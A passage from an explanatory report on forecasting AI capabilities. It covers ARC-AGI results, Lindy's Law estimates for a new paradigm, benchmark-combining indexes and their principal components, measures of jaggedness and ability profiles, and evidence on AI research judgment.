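|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few grids | 96.0%, Gemini 3 Deep Think, by March 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with harder rules | 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think, by March 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learn an unfamiliar game by playing | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 62.7% with the standard harness, up to 99.9% with OpenAI's context features |

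The scores for the first two versions come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey that also gives reasons one might discount them. The best entry in a contest with strict limits on computing reached only 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Companies can also generate enormous numbers of similar puzzles for training, so a high score could reflect training on similar puzzles more than reasoning. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because the companies don't disclose enough about their data.

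The result on the third version is harder to explain away. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a scoring rule that compares the number of actions an agent takes to finish each level with a human baseline. An agent that finished every level by trying things at random would score very low. Astra's near-perfect score with the better harness therefore means that it learned the games in about as few moves as the human baseline. That is close to what Chollet originally asked for, if one counts only moves and not the computation behind them. His claim that current methods can't handle novelty mostly no longer holds. The concern about efficiency remains, and nobody has built a comparable test for open-ended work.

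### How much time would a new paradigm take?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that even if skeptics are right that current AI methods lack something essential, human-level AI is not necessarily far away, because the missing advance may come soon.

He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Here the thing that lasts is the gap between major advances. If today is a random moment in a gap that began *a* years ago, the chance that the gap ends within the next *t* years is

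*t* / (*a* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance of an equally large advance is therefore 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, within three years and 9/(9 + 9), or 50%, within nine. It takes 27 years to reach 75%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the chance of an advance that large reaches 25% after about five years and 50% after sixteen. LeCun would keep deep learning and replace the language model, so the first calculation roughly fits his view. Marcus wants a bigger change, so his view is closer to the second calculation.

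Alexander adds that companies have had little reason to look for a replacement for scaling while it still works. If it stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried alternatives that have already been proposed, and then progress would resume.

The argument shows that "it needs a new paradigm" is not a good reason to ignore the subject, but it doesn't show that the advance will probably come soon. On Alexander's own figures, there is a 75% chance that no advance as large as the transformer arrives in the next three years.

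He considers two objections. The first is that later discoveries may be harder because researchers have already made the easy ones. He replies that fields also attract more researchers over time, which has tended to keep the pace roughly constant, and that AI is starting to help with the research. The second is that a new idea may take years to become useful, as the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. He replies that most of that time went into building up computing power, which companies now have. This second reply is reasonable for an idea that runs well on existing chips and data, but a method that learns from robots or from years of office work might need its own slow build-up.

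The rule also depends heavily on which advance one starts from. If one starts from chain-of-thought reasoning, which Alexander's list of landmarks places in 2024, the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within eight months. The list also includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967, and starting from that gives a 25% chance within about 20 years. The forecast therefore depends on a judgment about how important the missing advance is, and the skeptics and their opponents disagree about that.

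Finally, the rule gives the chance of *some* large advance, which may not be the one that is missing. A new architecture could be as important as the transformer and still not let a model learn on the job. If human-level AI needs two independent advances, each with a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of getting both in that time is about 6%. The advances probably aren't independent, because faster research would bring both forward, so the true figure should be somewhat higher.

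## Do AI abilities rise together or separately?

If AI abilities rise together, a forecaster can describe each model with a single number and extend the trend. Otherwise, each ability needs its own forecast, because progress in one, such as mathematics, is little help in predicting progress in others. Scores on existing benchmarks mostly rise together, but this is partly because developers work on many skills at once. An ability that nobody works on might not improve with the rest.

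### How an index combines many benchmarks

A single benchmark can't track AI for long, because early models score close to zero on hard tests and later models score near the maximum on easy ones. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, avoids this problem. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Some students take several of the exams, and examiners can tell from their results which exam was harder. They can then estimate every student's ability and every exam's difficulty together.

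Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to AI models. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the kind of index METR relied on when it estimated Anthropic's acceleration. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises as ability passes the difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Only the difference between *C* and *D* matters, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

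Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. WeirdML tests machine-learning programming on unusual problems, and ARC-AGI is Chollet's set of grid puzzles.

| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
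| 150 | 59% | 72% |

At an ability of 160, the formula gives about 76% on WeirdML and 95% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, separates models very well when their ability is near its difficulty, but improving models soon score close to the maximum.

The index estimates a model's ability from its benchmark scores. If a model scores 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, both scores imply an ability of 150, so one number fits them exactly. If it scores 59% and 25% instead, the WeirdML score still implies 150, but the ARC-AGI score implies 140. Choosing the ability with the smallest squared errors, as Ho and colleagues did, gives about 142. A model with that ability should score 43% on WeirdML and 33% on ARC-AGI, so the actual scores are 16 points above the prediction on WeirdML and 8 points below it on ARC-AGI. The index discards these errors, which show how uneven the model is.

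The formula's errors are fairly small. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation, although those scores were also used to fit it.

The size of an ECI point is harder to interpret than the ranking of models. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing of the scale comes from modeling assumptions, as it does with IQ, so these rates don't necessarily mean that progress more than doubled. Someone could stretch the top half of the scale, redraw the curves to match, and predict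 exactly the same scores. The models would stay in the same order, but the growth rates would change. Ho and colleagues offer a partial check, since their ability estimates closely track the length of task that an agent can complete.

### What the first component captures

The index assumes that one number is enough. Principal component analysis is a way to examine that assumption. A researcher combines the benchmark scores into a weighted sum, with the weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation among models. This sum is the first component. The second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If *k* benchmarks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share of the variance is

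(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With five unrelated benchmarks the share is 20%. With a correlation of 0.71 between each pair it is 77%.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 pretrained models that had not been through post-training. The eight benchmarks included tests of general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic and programming. The first component, a weighted average of all the scores, captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together captured about 97%. The second component mostly reflected mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming. Within each family of models, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation.

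Later studies of newer models found the same dominant component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. He gives 40–60% as the usual range when psychologists test people.

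Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) got a lower figure, about half, from a broader and more recent set of tests. It named the second component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. GPT-5 scored lowest. The component had positive weights on tests where an agent operates a computer or does simulated office work, and negative weights on tests of video and visual physics and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A high score therefore indicates that a model is good at agentic work but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

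Claudiness was only slightly larger than the second component expected from random data, so it could have been a fluke, but the pattern has lasted. Epoch AI now also calculates the index for single domains by keeping each benchmark's difficulty fixed and re-estimating the models' abilities. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. In May 2026, its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that Claude models were still better at software than their general index implied. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics indexes of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general indexes.

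Epoch AI scales all these domain indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. As a result, they show only which models are unusually good or bad at a subject for their general level. They can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than software, which is what a forecaster would most like to know.

Researchers also disagree about how many smaller components are real. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early study of 29 models that identified three separate factors. A later study of 591 models found two, including a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) points out that the number of factors depends as much on the rule for deciding how many to keep as on the data.

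### Skills that improve in the same years

Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Skills could correlate across AI models for a similar reason. In a sample that runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, the later models are better at nearly everything, so scores on two skills would correlate even if the skills were unrelated.

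Two skills can be strongly correlated across AI models even if training one does nothing for the other. For example, suppose developers raise both skills by 10 points a year, and each model's scores also vary independently at random with a standard deviation of 5 points. Among models from the same year, the two scores are uncorrelated. But across equal numbers of models from five successive years, the yearly gains contribute a variance of 200 to each score and chance contributes 25, so the correlation is 200/225, or 0.89. The first principal component would capture 94% of the variance in the two scores.

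Models' scores closely track their release dates. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) placed 757 models on a common ability scale and found a rank correlation of 0.88 between ability and release date. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Correlations were only slightly higher for pairs in the same category (0.79) than for pairs in different categories (0.68). Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models will tend to show higher correlations.

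To remove the trend over time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores and analyzed how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated. In that small sample, at least, time accounts for some of the general factor but far from all of it.

What remains still doesn't prove a shared ability, because models released on the same day can differ enormously in size and cost. *One Capability or Many?* describes an analysis of a public leaderboard in which a single factor explained 72% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and that factor tracked the models' number of parameters. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150, together with the much smaller GPT-5 nano, which has an ECI of 141. The larger model would beat the smaller one at most things even if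 its extra capacity helped each skill separately. A better test would compare models of similar cost from the same few months, but few such models exist and most have been tested on only some of the benchmarks.

Krakauer's evidence that models have become more specialized depends on a small sample. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models appeared. The later group contains only four models, which can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component must explain at least a third of the variance and would usually explain a good deal more by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a change.

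After he removed the first component, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. With five benchmarks of nearly equal weight, each model's remaining scores have to cancel out, which forces an average correlation of about −0.25. The average is therefore not evidence for his view that some of the negative correlations are real trade-offs between skills. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (+0.59), and school arithmetic correlated with short programming exercises (+0.53).

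The choice of benchmarks also favors a general factor. If every model scores zero on a test, its scores can't correlate with anything, so all of these analyses miss abilities that no model has yet. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. But developers are most likely to train for widely used tests, and Epoch AI warns that this can make its index overestimate some models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% factor partly as a criticism of the tests, since many may measure the same thing.

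### A shared ability or parallel investment?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly identical benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and developers have to work on each one separately. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities, and the scores still rise together.

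In 2024, Ruan and colleagues found some of the best evidence that AI abilities rise together. They fitted a formula using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. If agent skills were separate from other abilities, those benchmarks shouldn't have predicted them so well. But developers have since trained models heavily for agent work, so the relationship may have changed.

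Specialized models suggest that abilities can rise separately. On November 2, 2023, two Chinese companies released models of roughly the same size. Yi-34B, a general model, scores 117 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). DeepSeek Coder 33B, which DeepSeek trained mostly on code, scores 96, and the uncertainty ranges don't overlap. Epoch AI cautions that a specialized model can have a low ECI but be very capable in its own field. A developer can therefore build one ability without most of the others, at least by changing the pretraining data.

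Claudiness is weaker evidence for the contingent world, as Epoch AI admits. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. Companies also spend large sums on training tasks for particular industries, which suggests that skills don't carry over well, although they might spend that money even if skills did. Sun and colleagues found weak transfer to new kinds of problem after reinforcement learning, which is also consistent with the contingent world.

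Pretraining probably improves many abilities at once, while later training adds more to the ones a company chooses. That would explain why a common factor remains after adjusting for release date and why companies still have recognizable strengths. If abilities rose together only because developers invested in all of them, Epoch AI writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." The trend in the ECI would then depend on developers continuing to invest across the board, and it would give forecasters little reason to expect gains on tasks that nobody has built training data for.

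Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores still follow the general factor on an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which benchmarks would count as unusual.

### The jaggedness index

An index like the ECI measures how hard tasks are for AI models, not for people, so two models can have the same ECI even if only one has a roughly human pattern of strengths. Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index measures how human-like that pattern is. It starts from their *z* values, which measure how far a model is from the human average on each task, in human standard deviations.

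The calculation has three steps. Clip each *z* value so that it is never above 3 or below −3, take the average across tasks, and then take the standard deviation around that average:

*J* = √( Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² / *N* )

*N* is the number of tasks, *z*ᵢ is the clipped value for task *i*, and *z̄* is the average. *J* is 0 when a model has the same lead over people, or the same deficit, on every task. It reaches its maximum of 3 when a model is at the upper limit on half of the tasks and at the lower limit on the other half.

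Morris and colleagues work through the two Gemini models whose *z* values appeared earlier:

| Model | Mathematics competition | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The index fell because the newer model improved more on the puzzles, where its predecessor was weak. But with only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the model's two scores, so we can learn very little about Gemini from the result. If the index had included a third task, reading clock faces, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored two standard deviations below people on it, its index would have been 1.76 instead of 0.91. It would then have looked more jagged than its predecessor did on two tasks.

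The human baseline matters as much as the choice of tasks. Gemini's *z* of 1.99 compares it with the strong mathematics students who enter the AIME competition. The average adult would solve hardly any of the problems. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indexes would be about 2.0 and 1.3. The newer model would still be less jagged than the older one, but both would be considerably more jagged than they are against AIME entrants.

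Clipping stops one skill that is far above human level, such as multiplying long numbers, from dominating the index. But it also makes the index fall to zero once a model is at least three standard deviations above people at everything, even if the model is slightly past that level on some tasks and far past it on others. A falling index could therefore mean that weak abilities are catching up, or only that more abilities have reached the limit. Forecasters need the average and the individual *z* values to tell which.

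### Profiles of ten or eighteen abilities

A fuller profile needs a principled list of abilities, and psychology already has some. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of factor analyses. They defined artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and gave ten abilities 10 points each:

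| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | +6 |
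| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | +30 |

From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI score rose from 126 to 150, but the profile shows uneven gains across abilities. The average gain was 3 points per ability. Reasoning gained 7, while three of the ten abilities didn't change, including long-term memory storage, which stayed at zero. That fits Patel's complaint that models don't learn on the job. The standard deviation across abilities grew slightly, from 2.7 points to 3.1. (This isn't comparable with Morris and colleagues' index, since these points aren't human standard deviations.) GPT-5 is now well over a year old, and these figures don't show how its successors would do.

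The total of 57 depends on giving every ability equal weight, which Hendrycks and colleagues did to reward breadth. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding the scores lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. A system with full marks in nine abilities but no way to store new memories would get 90 out of 100, although it might be hopeless at a job that takes months to learn. Multiplying the scores instead would give it zero, which seems too harsh for a system that could still do a lot of useful work, so the table is more useful than either total.

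Human tests can also mislead when given to machines. They are short, and a model may have seen them or something very similar in training. They were also designed for people, nearly all of whom can perceive ordinary surroundings and remember what happened yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their score and don't offer it as a forecast of automation or economic effects.

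In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) designed a profile for choosing which work to give to AI. They compare the problem to judging a high jumper. An athlete's 85% success rate is little help without the height of the bar, but someone who knows the athlete can clear two meters can predict failure at three.

Prunty and colleagues listed 18 abilities in four groups: memory, executive control, understanding of objects and space, and social communication. A language model rated existing benchmark questions from 0 to 5 for how much of each ability they require, following written descriptions of each level. A system's profile shows the level of demand at which it starts to fail for each ability. This method lets researchers reuse large benchmarks, but it relies on one AI model to judge the questions that test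 others. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rating model only applies standards written by people.

They profiled six AI systems in this way and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each ability was to their work. The systems' performance varied more across abilities than across model families, so models from competing companies have broadly similar strengths and weaknesses, despite differences like Claudiness. Employees in different fields also tended to rate the same core abilities as important, which makes their jobs more alike than the titles suggest.

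The high-jump comparison hides a gap in the matching. The systems' profiles measure levels of ability, but the employees rated how important each ability is to a task, not the minimum level the task requires. Suppose a task depends 80% on language and 20% on spatial reasoning, and a system is at level 5 in language and level 1 in spatial reasoning. The weighted average is 4.2 out of 5, but the system will still fail if the task needs spatial reasoning at level 3. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the scores to decide which tasks to pilot first. Measuring the required levels directly would mean rating many examples of each task, and for most jobs nobody has collected them.

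## Why are models strong at some tasks and weak at others?

A capability profile shows where a model is weak but not why. The cause matters for forecasting because more practice material would fix a weakness caused by a task being rare, but not one caused by nobody knowing how to mark the answers.

### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

A network that learns by predicting text is trained most on whatever appears most often. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that this should affect accuracy even on tasks where frequency is logically irrelevant. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when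 it was an unlikely one.

In a 2024 follow-up, they tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for unlikely messages to 92% for likely ones, so reinforcement learning had raised the scores without removing the effect of likelihood.

Later results suggest that models can do rare tasks when they can work out the answer. The robot-sorting puzzles of Sun and colleagues used a programming language that no model had seen in pretraining, and a small model still learned to solve nearly all of them. The games in ARC-AGI-3 were also unfamiliar. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra, in a maximum-effort run with OpenAI's harness, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it finished, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it finished a game. Rarity probably still matters a lot for obscure facts, because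 a model can't deduce a date it never learned.

### Whether anyone can mark the answer

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Sun and colleagues' experiment isolates this cause quite well because it changed only the scoring and kept the network and the puzzles the same. When partial credit let the scoring distinguish slightly better attempts from worse ones, the network went from complete failure to near-complete success.

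Marking also has to be fast and accurate. AISI points out that the results of a strategic decision can take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to any one action. Human judges can assess the decision instead, but their verdicts carry less information than the results would. If two answers are equally likely to be the better one, a judge who picks correctly 95% of the time provides about 0.71 bits of information per verdict. A judge who is right 60% of the time provides about 0.03 bits, so about 25 of this judge's verdicts are needed to match one from the more accurate judge.

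In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) concludes from this kind of reasoning that checkability is a matter of degree. He argues that the standard training methods still work on tasks that are hard to check, though they take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over. The arithmetic supports him as long as judges do better than chance, because extra verdicts add no information when they don't.

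### Memory and context

A model's network normally stays fixed after release, so whatever the model learns during a job has to fit in its context, the text it can read while working. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserved its hidden reasoning, which shows how much the contents of the context can matter.

Jobs require far more context than games. An employee who reads and hears 20,000 words a day would take in four million words, or more than five million tokens, over 200 working days. A model with room for one million tokens would have to work from a summary, and whoever wrote the summary would have to guess which details would matter later. To address this, AISI's experts suggested lengthening contexts and improving how models use them, and finding efficient ways to adjust the network itself for a particular job.

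### Perception, movement and the human yardstick

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could more easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made people so good at both that they don't notice the effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so people are not very good at it and find it hard.

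Another explanation is that models have much more training data for some tasks than for others. The internet holds a vast amount of writing but very little data on the forces and muscle movements involved in folding a shirt. If missing data is the main problem, recording enough movement should help a great deal, but robots may need much better methods if evolution has made physical skills intrinsically complex. Driverless taxis fit the data explanation reasonably well, since their developers collected enormous amounts of driving data, but no experiment has cleanly separated the two explanations.

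The paradox may also be partly due to which tasks people notice. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, or hard for both, and nobody finds those surprising.

Perception on a screen is improving quickly. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page includes results from Chartography, a test of reading specialized graphics such as contour maps and survival curves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45% and GPT-6 Astra scored 71%. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 71.6%, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.2%. The test also requires professional knowledge and several steps of reasoning, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model can't see the chart.

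Like Moravec's explanation, jaggedness is partly about people. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally or recite a page after one reading, but the usual measures use the human pattern as a flat baseline and count only the machine's departures from it. Averaging also hides how uneven individual people are. If ten specialists, each in a different field, score 100 in their own field and 20 in the other nine, their average is 28 in every field. That average looks perfectly even, and a model with the same scores as one of the specialists would look jagged beside it.

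People's abilities are uneven too, but in familiar ways. An employer can safely assume that someone who wins a mathematics medal can also read a clock. In 2025, that assumption failed for Gemini Deep Think.

### A model of users who can't see the gaps

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats this unpredictability as an economic problem. He places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answers at randomly scattered points and estimates the rest from the nearest known points on either side. The true answer wanders randomly between them, so the expected squared error for a task at *x* is

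σ²(*x*) = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

where *a* and *b* are the nearest known points. The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. It peaks at 0.5 in a gap of length 2 and at 2 in a gap of length 8.

Gans compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 meters, where long spans are unsafe. The average span is 5 meters. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is

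0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters

If the user can tolerate an average span of up to 6 meters, the bridge seems safe enough to cross based on the simple average, but not based on the experienced average. A user who could see the supports would still benefit from a bridge that is too risky to cross blindly, because they could use the short spans and avoid the long ones.

Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters. The experienced average falls to 3.4 meters, so even a blind user should now cross, but 80% of the distance is still on the longer spans. Gans therefore predicts that scaling makes AI more reliable overall without changing its relative unevenness. He also predicts that showing users where a model is reliable helps most while the model is too unreliable to trust everywhere. The consultants who trusted GPT-4 on the misleading case would have benefited from that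 information.

The figures 5 and 6.8 differ only because the evaluator counts each span once. A benchmark that sampled tasks in proportion to how often users encounter them would give 6.8. The prediction about scaling also depends on the known points being scattered at random, but companies deliberately add training where they see demand or weakness.

### A model of training as a limited budget

Each training step adjusts the network to reduce its error, and the adjustment improves some abilities more than others. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) calculate each ability's share of the step's immediate effect, with the shares adding up to one. They define jaggedness as the variance of the total gains across abilities.

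Suppose training has 100 units of effect to spread over four abilities, each unit yields one point, and mathematics gets 70 units while the others get 10 each. The average gain is 25 points and the variance is

(45² + 3 × 15²) / 4 = 675

An even split would give zero. Doubling the budget with the same split doubles every gain, so mathematics still improves seven times as much as the rest.

Abilities can also share parts of the network, which Shu and Wei call coupling. If every other ability also received half of the gain in mathematics, each would gain 45 points instead of 10. The variance would then fall to about 117, ignoring smaller spillovers. If the coupling were negative, training one ability would damage another.

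The paper's theoretical model predicts that uneven training effects early on will forecast uneven abilities later, that a larger AI model with the same narrow objective will stay uneven, and that adding an explicit objective for a neglected ability will revive it. Developers could test these predictions during training, but the paper offers theory rather than experiments.

The proof of Shu and Wei's central theorem, that concentrated training must produce uneven gains, has a gap. Suppose one ability gets 7 units of training at a stage when each unit yields 1 point, and another gets 1 unit at a stage when each yields 7. Both gain 7 points despite very unequal shares of training. Shu and Wei's assumptions allow yields to vary this way, so the theorem holds only if yields stay nearly constant. The idea of a limited budget is still plausible, and it fits Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where developers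 pay for each ability separately.

### Research judgment as a test case

Research judgment is knowing which questions to pursue and which methods to try. It is a good case for comparing the possible causes because it is valuable and some parts of it are much easier to grade than others.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 prompts, each describing a research problem. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. For each pair, a model must choose the proposal that this researcher preferred.

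Claude Fable 5 scored 60%. The estimated human score is 77%, based on researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher whose preference served as the label. The other 18 models did no better than chance, within the margin of error. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general agent benchmarks.

Even Fable 5's result could be due to chance. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, their scores would typically range from about 40% to 60%, and the actual scores ranged from about 41% to 60%. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time, which is better evidence that it has some skill.

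Noisy labels are an obvious rival explanation for the low scores. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% where the researcher supplying the label was strongly confident. Suppose each label is right with probability *a*, a judge is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent. Then

agreement = ½ + ½(2*a* − 1)(2*m* − 1)

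If the labels are perfect, Fable 5 is right 60% of the time and the researchers 77%. If the labels are right only 87% of the time, Fable 5's corrected score is about 64% and the researchers' is about 87%. Random errors in the labels pull both scores toward 50%, which makes the gap look smaller than it is, so they can't have created it. With so few pairs, though, chance could account for some of the gap.

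Shared bias is harder to rule out. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalize, and 21% to different ways of weighing importance, novelty and tractability. Only 17% came from someone misreading a proposal. So there was often no agreed right answer, and a model that disagreed with the label could have had better judgment.

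The researchers also had help that the models lacked. After spending about six minutes alone on each proposal, they discussed it with a colleague for about four minutes. The result therefore doesn't compare the models with researchers working alone.

Some of the errors seem to come from focusing on the wrong thing more than from poor judgment. According to Baig and colleagues' summary, Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it got only about 4 of the 18 same-prompt pairs right, well below chance. Models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but many did anyway. Removing the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

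*SoundnessBench* (2026) shows how much a model's performance can depend on the prompt. Under a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, approved nearly everything, so it recognized every proposal that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognized 55.6% of the unsound proposals and 74.4% of the sound ones. The new prompt alone raised its average across the two groups from about 53% to 65%.

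Models do much better on questions that an experiment can settle. In Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior that benchmarks could measure. Anthropic gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat the researchers'. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

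*TasteVal* (2026) measures how well models design experiments. A model with better judgment designs experiments that need less computation to reach a given result. Todd notes that scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites analyses in which AI now exceeds a human expert baseline at this kind of work.

Choosing a research question seems harder for models than designing a study. Hall and Myers compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

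*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models proposed the kinds of tasks and methods that researchers were working on, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the models had not simply found good ideas that people had missed.

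These results fit the view that checkability matters more than whether a task counts as "research", but *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) complicates it. The paper tested 14 models on choosing between ways to continue a long project, with questions constructed by two methods. On engineering choices, the models averaged 58.1% with one method and 35.9% with the other, compared with 50.9% and 50.8% on research choices. Engineering is usually easier to check, yet the models' combined average was slightly lower on it. This suggests that being able to test finished code doesn't guarantee good judgment about which approach to try.

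### Is the unevenness shrinking?

Models have improved quickly in several areas where they were known to be weak, including chart reading and learning unfamiliar games. Todd adds examples from work that is hard to grade. On Harvey LAB, a test of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. LMCA compares models' ratings of philosophical and other conceptual arguments with experts' ratings, and Todd extrapolates that models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. He also cites the rising sales of partly AI-written books, though sales are better evidence of adoption than of quality.

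LMCA has the same weakness as TASTE, since it treats agreement with experts as success. Todd allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other abilities. His main point is that AI can be worse at some tasks and still be improving at them, and he estimates that it is a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check.

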